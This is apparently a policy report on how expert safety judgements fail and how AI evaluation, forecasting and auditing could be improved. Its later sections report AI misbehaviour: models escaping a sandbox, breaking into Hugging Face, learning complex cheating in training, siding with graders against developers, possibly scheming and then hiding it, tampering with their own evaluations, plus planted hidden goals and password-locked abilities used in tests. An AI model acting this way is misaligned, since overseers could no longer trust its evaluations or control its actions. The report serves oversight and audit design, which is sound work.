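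Most often, the tests left out the people or conditions that mattered. The leaded petrol study included no children, and the thalidomide tests included no pregnancies. In Boeing's tests, pilots didn't face the confusion of a real emergency. AI developers can make the same mistake by testing a chatbot on healthy volunteers for a few weeks, when the people most at risk may be isolated users who talk to it every night. Adding more healthy volunteers would make the result more precise but no more relevant to those users.

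Over time, people also came to treat a lack of reported harm as evidence of safety. A clean record is informative only if harm would probably have shown up in it. The 1959 experts heard that the Public Health Service knew of no clinical poisoning from making or using leaded petrol since 1926, apart from accidents when workers cleaned tanks. Nobody was measuring children's IQ against their exposure to lead, so this record would have looked almost the same whether or not the petrol was harming them. Slow harms from chatbots could go unrecorded in the same way.

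A related mistake is to treat survival as proof of a safety margin. The shuttle returned safely with damaged O-rings, so NASA concluded that the damage was tolerable. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it kept weakening or shortening a test because nothing bad had followed the last release.

Objections failed to change these decisions for very different reasons. Henderson warned the public in a speech that the *New York Times* covered, so the authorities knew about his objection and went ahead anyway. Thiokol's engineers objected inside their company, and their recommendation was lost on its way up through two organisations. OpenAI heard from expert testers who felt that something was slightly off about GPT-4o, but it gave more weight to its measurements. A rule that objections must reach the top would have helped at NASA but done little for Henderson.

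People can also forget the conditions attached to an assurance. The 1926 committee gave permission but demanded more research, and the country acted only on the permission. METR's judgement on GPT-5 was conditional too, since it covered only one further modest improvement to the model. Somebody has to be responsible for noticing when such a condition no longer holds.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

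All five cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often expert assurances fail or whether the warning signs they share reliably predict failure. Plenty of successful projects have also overruled worried engineers. Suppose this happened in 90% of projects that failed and 60% of those that succeeded. Learning that a project had overruled an objection would then raise its estimated chance of failure from 5% to only about 7%.

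*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 forum post, tries to avoid this problem by comparing Challenger with a success. It credits the Moon landings to a sequence of tests that NASA followed without skipping a step, and to the 20-month halt after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. The halt is a good example of choosing safety over speed, but the programme was less orderly than the post suggests. In 1968 NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon earlier than planned, partly because the lunar module wasn't ready. If the crew had died, that change of plan under schedule pressure would probably be a standard example of engineering failure.

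The post's main example from AI is Claude Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, Anthropic used the model to debug the software used to evaluate it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit such a role to influence the test. The post compares this to NASA knowingly flying with damaged O-rings. The comparison is too strong as a claim about damage, because the O-rings had visibly burned and nobody has shown that Opus 4.6 tampered with anything. It is fairer as a claim about procedure, because both organisations recorded a known problem and carried on without saying how bad it would have to get before they stopped.

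AI models also change much faster than drugs or aircraft, which makes some harms easier to limit. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, whereas lead from old exhaust is still in the soil. But a harm that comes from a feature many models share, such as flattery or long-term memory, would continue each time a model was replaced. The older products also changed after experts assessed them. Boeing strengthened MCAS, and the oil industry sold far more lead than the 1926 committee had seen. Similarly, an AI developer may patch its safeguards after outside testers have finished.

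AI mostly lacks powerful regulators, and so did some of the earlier cases. In the oldest case, the US Public Health Service noted in 1959 that it had no legal authority over the amount of lead in petrol, and that no federal or state law covered the additive's effects on health. It relied on the manufacturers to keep a voluntary agreement, much as AI evaluators now rely on developers for access. West Germany had no strict system for approving new drugs in 1957 either. The FAA did have strong powers and still let the 737 MAX fly on Boeing's assumptions. Kelsey's refusal shows that a regulator willing to use such powers can block a product without knowing exactly what is wrong with it.

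### Who has to prove what

Kelsey and the 1926 committee both had too little evidence, and they reached opposite decisions because they applied different rules. Kelsey wanted the company to show that thalidomide was safe. The committee looked for good grounds to ban leaded petrol, found none, and let sales resume. AI policy involves the same choice about who carries the burden of proof.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from gathering it. They cite industries that used such demands to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Fossil fuel companies and their allies later made a similar argument about climate change. Casper and colleagues see a parallel in the debate over SB 1047, a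 California AI safety bill. Several members of Congress opposed the bill, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties, and Governor Gavin Newsom called for rules based on empirical evidence when he vetoed it in 2024.

They also think the existing evidence is biased towards reassurance. Companies choose which incidents to explain. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and the record can't include disasters that haven't happened yet.

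Tobacco is an imperfect precedent for acting on AI risk before there is more proof. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the tobacco industry was denying it. The evidence for catastrophic harm from AI is much thinner and consists largely of capability tests, incidents and arguments about future models. The tobacco industry's dishonest demand for proof doesn't show that a similar demand about AI is wrong, but it does give people a reason to ask who benefits from waiting. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 academics behind a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had ties to AI companies that the article didn't disclose.

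More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a system, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or publish risk assessments. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. The academics they criticise had asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, so the two groups may disagree less than their argument suggests.

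Leaded petrol shows why the distinction matters. Even if the 1926 committee was right that its evidence couldn't justify a ban, a law requiring regular measurements of lead in the population would have been much cheaper, and the committee had asked for nearly that. The 1959 experts said such measurements, with 1926 as a baseline, would have allowed a more objective decision. They would have shown how much lead people were absorbing and given researchers a reason to study children sooner, although they wouldn't have shown on their own that lead was lowering children's IQ. Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that only the EU required developers to monitor their most advanced systems after release and report on their effects.

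People who want a higher standard of proof reply that false alarms are harmful too. The case of Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, is almost the reverse of thalidomide. Lawsuits claimed that Bendectin caused birth defects, and its manufacturer stopped selling it in 1983, although studies didn't support the claim. The FDA approved the same drug combination again in 2013, so for 30 years pregnant American women with severe nausea had no drug approved to treat it. Holding back a safe AI model does similar harm, which is harder to see than a crash because nobody can identify the people the model would have helped.

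Casper and colleagues answer that process rules impose little burden. They call the downside of registering models "practically negligible" compared with the risks, because at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. This is convincing for registration and incident reports, but less so for the full set of 15 measures they propose, which includes independent risk assessments that could delay a release by weeks. They note that the leading developers have already promised to take many of these measures voluntarily, but smaller companies haven't, and might find them much harder.

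Some simple arithmetic shows how the two kinds of mistake trade off. Let p be the probability that a product will cause serious harm, H the size of that harm, and C the cost of waiting. Let q be the chance that waiting would reveal the harm in time to prevent it. Waiting is worthwhile when

p × q × H > C

Suppose the harm would be 200 times as bad as the delay. If waiting would certainly reveal the problem, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 0.5%. If waiting has only a 10% chance of revealing it, the probability has to be above 5%. Requiring proof that harm is likely would set the threshold much too high in either case.

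The value of q explains why more time doesn't always help. If the 1926 committee had spent another two years examining adult drivers, it would almost certainly have found nothing. But a study of children might have been worth a long wait. Developers and regulators who disagree about delaying an AI model could therefore make progress by saying what they expect to learn during the delay and which result would change their minds.

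## How accurate expert safety judgements are, and how to score them

Finding out how often experts are wrong when they call something safe requires following every approval from a given period for years, not just the famous failures. Researchers have done this for new drugs in the United States.

### How often early approvals hold up

The FDA approved 222 new drugs and biological treatments from 2001 through 2010. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) found that 32% of them, or about 71, had a safety event after approval. These events were withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label) and safety communications. The study followed the treatments until February 2017, so each had at least six years for a problem to appear.

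Most trials that support an FDA approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. The approvals held up fairly well given such limited evidence. Only a few of the later safety events were withdrawals, and in most cases the drug stayed on sale with a stronger warning. The experts had usually been right to approve the drug, but they had missed or underestimated part of its risk.

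Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had safety events at less than half the rate of the others, perhaps because the easiest cases are reviewed fastest. Drugs approved close to the agency's deadline had more safety events, as did those with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs of benefit.

Safety problems can take years to surface. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. The 69% isn't comparable with the 32% above because it counts any new label warning. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%).

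There seems to be no similar count for AI models. It would be hard to make one, because no authority issues the equivalent of a boxed warning.

The early assurance that the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines were safe has largely held. The FDA authorised both in December 2020. According to *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months*, nobody then had data on the Pfizer vaccine beyond two months after vaccination. About half of the trial's 44,165 participants aged 16 or over received the vaccine, and the vaccine's safety record was still good at six months. *COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination and 4-Year All-Cause Mortality Among Adults* (Semenzato, Le Vu and colleagues, 2025) compared 22.7 million vaccinated French adults under 60 with 5.9 million unvaccinated ones and found no increase in deaths among the vaccinated over a median of 45 months. People who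 choose vaccination may be healthier to begin with, which could hide a small harm but would be much less likely to hide a large one.

The trials did miss a rare harm, myocarditis, which is an inflammation of the heart muscle. Neither vaccine's original trial reported it, and the first reports came from Israel in April 2021, according to *Clinical Presentation and Outcomes of Myocarditis Post mRNA Vaccination*. *COVID-19 Vaccination and the Rate of Immune and Autoimmune Adverse Events* gives a rate of 40.6 cases per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29, or about 1 in 25,000. Even if everyone vaccinated in Pfizer's trial had been a male in that age group, there would have been about a 41% chance of seeing no cases.

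Symptoms usually began about three days after vaccination, so following the same participants for another year wouldn't have helped. Finding the problem took more people and about four months of mass vaccination. The discovery didn't overturn the decision to authorise. The same review cites an estimate that a million vaccinations of young males could prevent 560 hospital admissions, though that figure depends on how much virus is circulating. A rare chatbot harm that appears quickly could be found in the same way during a staged release.

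### Calibration and the Brier score

Base rates describe approvals in general, so judging a particular expert requires recording the expert's probabilities and comparing them with what happened. Calibration is how well the two match. If an expert is well calibrated, about 90% of the models they call "90% likely to be safe" will turn out to be safe.

An expert can be perfectly calibrated and still not be much use. Suppose three experts each estimate the probability that a new model will have a serious safety failure within six months. They do this for ten models, and two of the ten fail. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise:

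Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Expert | Forecast probability of failure | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for all ten models | 0.160 |
| B | 1% for all ten models | 0.196 |
| C | 5% for seven models, none of which failed; 50% for the other three, two of which failed | 0.077 |

Expert A loses 0.04 on each of the eight safe models and 0.64 on each of the two failures, for a total of 1.6, or 0.16 per model. A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a risky model from a safe one. B loses almost nothing on the safe models but 0.98 on each failure. C scores best because C's doubts were about the models that failed.

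Ten forecasts are far too few to rank real experts. If only one of the ten models had failed, A would have scored 0.100 and B 0.098, so B's overconfidence would have looked like slightly better judgement.

### Weighting experts by their record

A developer that consults several experts also has to decide how much each opinion should count. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this, called the classical model, which tests the experts before relying on them. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the arithmetic:

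1. Choose test questions. The analyst picks questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't.
2. Ask for ranges. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high number, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth lies below them. These numbers create four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.
3. Score calibration. The analyst compares the share of true answers that fell in each bin, s, with the expected share, p, by calculating T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck.
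4. Score informativeness. Narrow ranges score higher than wide ones, because an expert who says "somewhere between zero and a billion" is rarely wrong and never helpful.
5. Multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined forecast scores best.
6. Ask the real question, and average the experts' probability distributions using those weights.

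The table shows three imaginary experts who each answer 20 test questions. A perfect result would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four bins. The informativeness scores are invented.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Informativeness | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 86% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.105 | 1.5 | 14% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | almost none |

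Expert C sounds the most precise, but the truth fell outside C's 90% ranges half the time.

Weights based on experts' answers to test questions don't necessarily follow seniority. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 test questions and then estimated how likely various elderly patients with a broken hip were to die within 30 days. Only two participants, both surgical residents (doctors still in training), had calibration scores above 0.05, and they received 93% of the weight. With these weights, the panel's estimates ranged from 12% to 51%, compared with 21% to 63% with equal weights.

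*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the usual 5% level. To test whether the differences between experts were due to luck, the researchers shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If they were, a real panel's average calibration would rank among the top 5% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, so some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

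A fair test of the weights needs questions that weren't used to set them. Robert Clemen tried this on 14 studies, and the weighted panel beat an equally weighted one in nine, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights with 80% of each study's questions and scored the panels on the rest. The weighted panel won in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of the larger set of 49. It won by giving narrower ranges, although its average calibration was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for the equally weighted panel.

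For single best estimates, most of the benefit may come from asking experts for ranges, not from weighting the experts. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' best guesses gave errors about 1.65 times as large as the full method, which does both, and 1.46 times as large as an equally weighted average of the experts' whole distributions. Asking for ranges therefore cut the error by about 32%, and adding the weights brought the cut to about 39%. This comparison seems to have used the same questions that set the weights, so it may overstate even the small extra gain from weighting.

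*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that supporters judge the method by its own formula, calibration times informativeness. This objection also applies to the 42 wins out of 49. Someone who cares much more about calibration than narrow ranges might prefer equal weights.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) includes Bolger and Rowe's criticism that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. In a study of melting ice sheets with 16 test questions, seven experts' weights ranged from zero to 100% depending on which 13 of the questions the analysts used.

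Calleo adds that test questions are often related. If five of them concern the same region in the same unusual year, one surprise counts against every expert five times. In his simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Some of the experts who failed in Cooke's studies may therefore be better calibrated than their scores indicate.

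AI developers could try the method fairly easily because they have many test results that outside experts haven't seen. They could ask the experts to predict those results before asking whether a model is safe to release. But results from one model are closely related, so Calleo's problem would be severe. Predicting a test score is also a different skill from predicting the model's effects on the world. Colson and Cooke point out that analysts rarely get to see the answers to the questions they most want to ask, which is why they need experts.

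### How experts have done on AI

Experts have tended to underestimate how soon AI systems would do well on difficult tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most thought this would happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. On the same test, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

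The same thing happened in programming. The institute's median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult competition problems. GPT-5.2, now an old model, scored 33% on one set of those problems.

Experts made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much AI would help people in practice. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of the trial in which AI gave laboratory novices no measurable help. The group included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects.

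| Median forecast of how many novices would finish the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew most about the work but forecast least accurately, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. However, the groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. The trial result is uncertain too, and the true rate with AI could be as high as about 13%. At that rate, the superforecasters would be nearly right, but the virologists would still be wrong.

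A release decision requires forecasts of both how capable a model is and what people will manage to do with it. Experts have underestimated one and overestimated the other, so a developer can't correct their judgements by raising them all or lowering them all.

It is also doubtful whether experts stick to their own conditional forecasts. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. By that forecast, the result for o3 should have raised the estimate fivefold. But Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 people some months after that result, and the median was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of the disaster. The two surveys covered different groups, and the later group may have had other reasons to give a low estimate. Still, policymakers who rely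 on conditional forecasts should check whether experts still believe them once a model has the capability in question.

### Turning test scores into risk estimates

Structured elicitation is a way to estimate, from a model's score on a cybersecurity test, how much damage criminals will do with the model, which the test doesn't measure. Experts receive the same evidence, estimate a probability separately, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again.

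In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate risk from benchmark results for one step of an imagined attack, in which a criminal group has broken into a large company and needs to create working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The researchers showed the experts five tasks from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve.

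The experts thought the models of the time would raise the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded responses from two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

The wide range came mostly from a split between the two discussion groups. On the fourth task, everyone in Group A ended between 55% and 60%, and both remaining members of Group B ended at 33%. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model with that much skill would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than a self-contained puzzle. An uplift study could settle this, but more test results of the same kind wouldn't, because the groups disagreed about what the same evidence meant.

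Discussion probably widened the gap. One member of Group A began at 40% on that task and moved to 55% after five minutes with colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. If the researchers had run only one group, they would have seen close agreement and might have mistaken it for accuracy.

The uncertainty also grows as analysts combine steps. The full scenario has three steps that each have a probability of success. If the estimates for each step ranged from 40% to 65%, the highest estimate of all three succeeding would be more than four times the lowest.

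*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to models with tens of quantities, each estimated at five levels of AI capability. Experts get much longer than the 15 minutes per task that Murray and colleagues allowed. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does similar work on biology. It estimates that if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Reviewers gave similar median estimates, but all of them were highly uncertain.

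### Testing the testers

Nobody can tell from a clean report alone whether a model had no faults or the testers missed some. A planted-fault exercise distinguishes these cases. One team builds a fault into a model, such as a hidden goal or an ability that appears only after a secret password, and another team tests the model without knowing what the fault is.

Suppose testers examine 20 models with planted faults and 20 normal ones, in random order. They find the fault in 16 of the 20 altered models (80%) and report a fault in two of the normal ones (10%). A normal model is therefore 4.5 times as likely as an altered one to get a clean report (90% divided by 20%). Someone who put the chance of such a fault at 10% before testing should lower it to about 2.4% after a clean report. The normal models are essential because, without them, a team that reported a fault every time would get a perfect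 score.

Each altered model takes work to build, so real exercises are likely to use only a few. Even if testers found the fault in five out of five altered models, their true success rate could be as low as 55%.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. The people who plant them can include only faults they have thought of, and testers who know they are in an exercise will look harder than they would in routine testing. The measured success rate is therefore probably too high for natural faults. A poor result is more informative than a good one, since testers who can't find a planted fault are unlikely to find one that nobody knows about.

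### Disasters too rare to score

None of these methods can directly score forecasts of rare catastrophes, which are the most important ones. Suppose the true probability that a model causes a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and an expert estimates 1 in 100,000. The expert is wrong by a factor of 100, but the average Brier score penalty for this error is the square of the difference between the two probabilities, or about one-millionth of a point.

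Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much either. If one expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, ten years without an epidemic favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.13. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

Researchers therefore need questions that will be answered soon and that bear on the catastrophe, such as those in OpenAI's frozen forecasts or questions about near misses. For example, before the laboratory trial's result came out, Parry and colleagues asked experts to forecast both the result and the risk of a major outbreak. They later asked how other trial results would change that risk. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Researchers can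 then test part of each expert's reasoning, but the link between the trial and an outbreak remains a matter of opinion.

The trial changed participants' risk estimates fairly little. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. That spread narrowed noticeably afterwards, but participants had also seen one another's forecasts, so they may simply have moved towards the group. Using only the estimates of the 15 people who best predicted the trial would have made little difference, since their median before the result was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone else.

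A record of past forecasts can at least show how much to discount an expert's confidence. Under the worst-case formula for expert doubt, an expert who is 99% sure that a system is very reliable can justify a failure probability no lower than about 1 in 100 before testing. If that expert's "99% sure" claims come true only 90% of the time, the figure is closer to 1 in 10. Checking about 50 such claims on ordinary questions from the expert's field would usually be enough to tell a 1% error rate from a 10% one, without waiting for a catastrophe.

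## Who checks the experts, and with what access

Scoring experts fairly requires someone to record their mistakes as carefully as their successes. Most people who judge an AI model safe work for the company that wants to release it, and the outsiders who test it usually need that company's goodwill to test the next one. Developers and their critics now mostly agree that some outside checking is useful, but disagree about how much the checkers should see and whether anyone should have to act on the findings.

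### Why a developer and an outsider can disagree

A developer and the public can agree on how risky a model is and still disagree about releasing it. Suppose both put the chance of a serious failure at 10%. The failure would do $100 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $5 billion. Releasing the model now is worth $1 billion to the developer and $4 billion to society as a whole, including the developer. The expected result of release is a $500 million gain for the developer and a $6 billion loss for society. An outside expert who confirms the 10% figure doesn't change either amount. Changing the developer's decision would require making it liable for more of the damage, or an enforced rule.

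The prospect of a gain can also affect the estimate itself. Merck saw extra heart attacks in its trial and preferred the explanation that cleared its drug. AI test results leave at least as much room for interpretation. So do the thresholds, as Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 showed. An independent reader helps most with this second problem.

Outside testers face pressure too, because they rely on access that companies give voluntarily, as Lawrence Chan told Axios. Donations fund METR, but it accepts free access and computing from the companies it assesses. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Robin Bloomfield, who helped to review DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because people with the right expertise have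 usually met through work.

These disclosures are evidence of an incentive, but nobody has shown that METR softened a finding. Evaluators have also published information that developers probably didn't welcome. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and SecureBio reported how little time it got with GPT-6 Astra.

Developers more visibly influence what the outsiders examine. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's investigation and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI addressed that question itself, reporting that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model,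 and that training had then reinforced it. The admission was damaging, but outsiders have only OpenAI's account of the cause.

### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for better access. Auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and would examine the whole company as well as its models. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits.

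An auditor can be right about one model and still misjudge the company's overall safety. The public chatbot may be well protected while staff use a riskier model internally. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, got out of its sandbox while only employees had access to it, so an audit of ChatGPT alone would have missed the problem. The company may also relax a filter the week after the audit, or a thief may steal the model and run it without the public product's protections.

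Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors could establish | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
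| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; safety cases; incident records; staff in several departments | Whether the company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems in areas nobody sampled; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model, all training data and safety-related internal messages | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring or hardware |
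| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

At AAL-1, the auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. They might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they gather most of the evidence themselves and check that the model they tested is the one customers get. An AAL-3 audit could support a claim that the company has trained no large model in secret. AAL-4 is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side must assume the other might cheat.

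METR's evaluation of GPT-5 looks like AAL-1, because it combined about three weeks of tests with written answers from OpenAI that METR couldn't verify. SecureBio's four business days with Astra fell short of even AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 to be the minimum for advanced AI, and they want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 with heavy investment.

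Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training as well, because a model might scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it before anyone tests the finished version. Evaluators would first test intermediate versions, then study the training data, and then review how the company responded to each warning sign. MINT Research describes an early example, in which Apollo tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. The review could run alongside training, so it need not delay a release.

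### Rules for evaluators

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, SecureBio, AVERI and five other groups founded in December 2025. It covers access, conflicts of interest, control over methods, reporting and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio has published how it applies each part:

- It asks for the model in nearly its final form and for a version without safety training, and states publicly which versions it got.
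- It discloses any funding, and never accepts money that depends on the results.
- It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions.
- Developers see the report before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable.
- If it removes anything, it says whether the removal materially affects the conclusions.

These rules make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result, but they bind only the evaluator. SecureBio could disclose that its time with Astra was too short, but it had no way to get more. AEF-1 may therefore be most useful as a source of terms for a future law or contract.

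Governments have also begun to write guidance. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers evaluators shared methods. It does not cover red-teaming or tests of agents, the areas where recent models have caused the most problems.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify that they keep their safety commitments. NPR reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement. An evaluator with this access could read internal incident reports, talk to the engineers, and start work before a model is finished.

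Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, which also helps sell Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR notes that neither company's press release addressed this conflict. Accenture might lose valuable business if it embarrassed Anthropic, which is why Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. Anthropic has since given a METR team employee-like access too, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. METR has no consulting business to protect, but it still depends on Anthropic for access.

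OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo is narrower but better in one respect, because Apollo will check claims specific enough to be proven false. Brundage and colleagues complain that developers' safety promises are usually too vague to verify.

Access alone doesn't make an evaluator independent. An evaluator with employee-like access could see almost everything and still be unable to publish it, or could lose the position after an unwelcome report. The contract has to specify who chooses the questions, who controls the final text, and what happens if the company ends the arrangement early.

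### A standards body

Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in a July essay. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Elon Musk suggested instead that companies test one another's models. Rivals have the skill and a motive to look hard for faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them.

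Brundage and colleagues want a body that would accredit the auditors, repeat some of their audits, and fine them or withdraw their credentials if the work was poor. The precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after Enron and other accounting scandals. Governments would approve the new body's standards, and many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

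The two proposals could fit together, but if an industry body tested models without government backing, its members could leave or ignore it, as companies can under current arrangements. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." Those tools include a duty to fix the problems testers find.

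### What the law requires

The table separates legal duties from promises as of December 2026.

| Arrangement | What it involves | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers use independent evaluators if they can find qualified ones | Voluntary, but following it helps to show compliance with the Act |
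| Illinois SB 315 | An annual independent audit, with a published summary | Binding from January 1, 2028, for frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies work with an outside auditor or evaluator | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outside teams | None beyond each company's own contracts |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers would have to embed outside evaluators | None unless Congress passes it |

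The Illinois law is the firmest American commitment, but it requires audits of compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a developer followed every required procedure without concluding that its models are safe. At AAL-2 prices, an audit would cost a company at the revenue threshold around 0.2% of its annual revenue, so expense is a weak objection for the firms the law covers.

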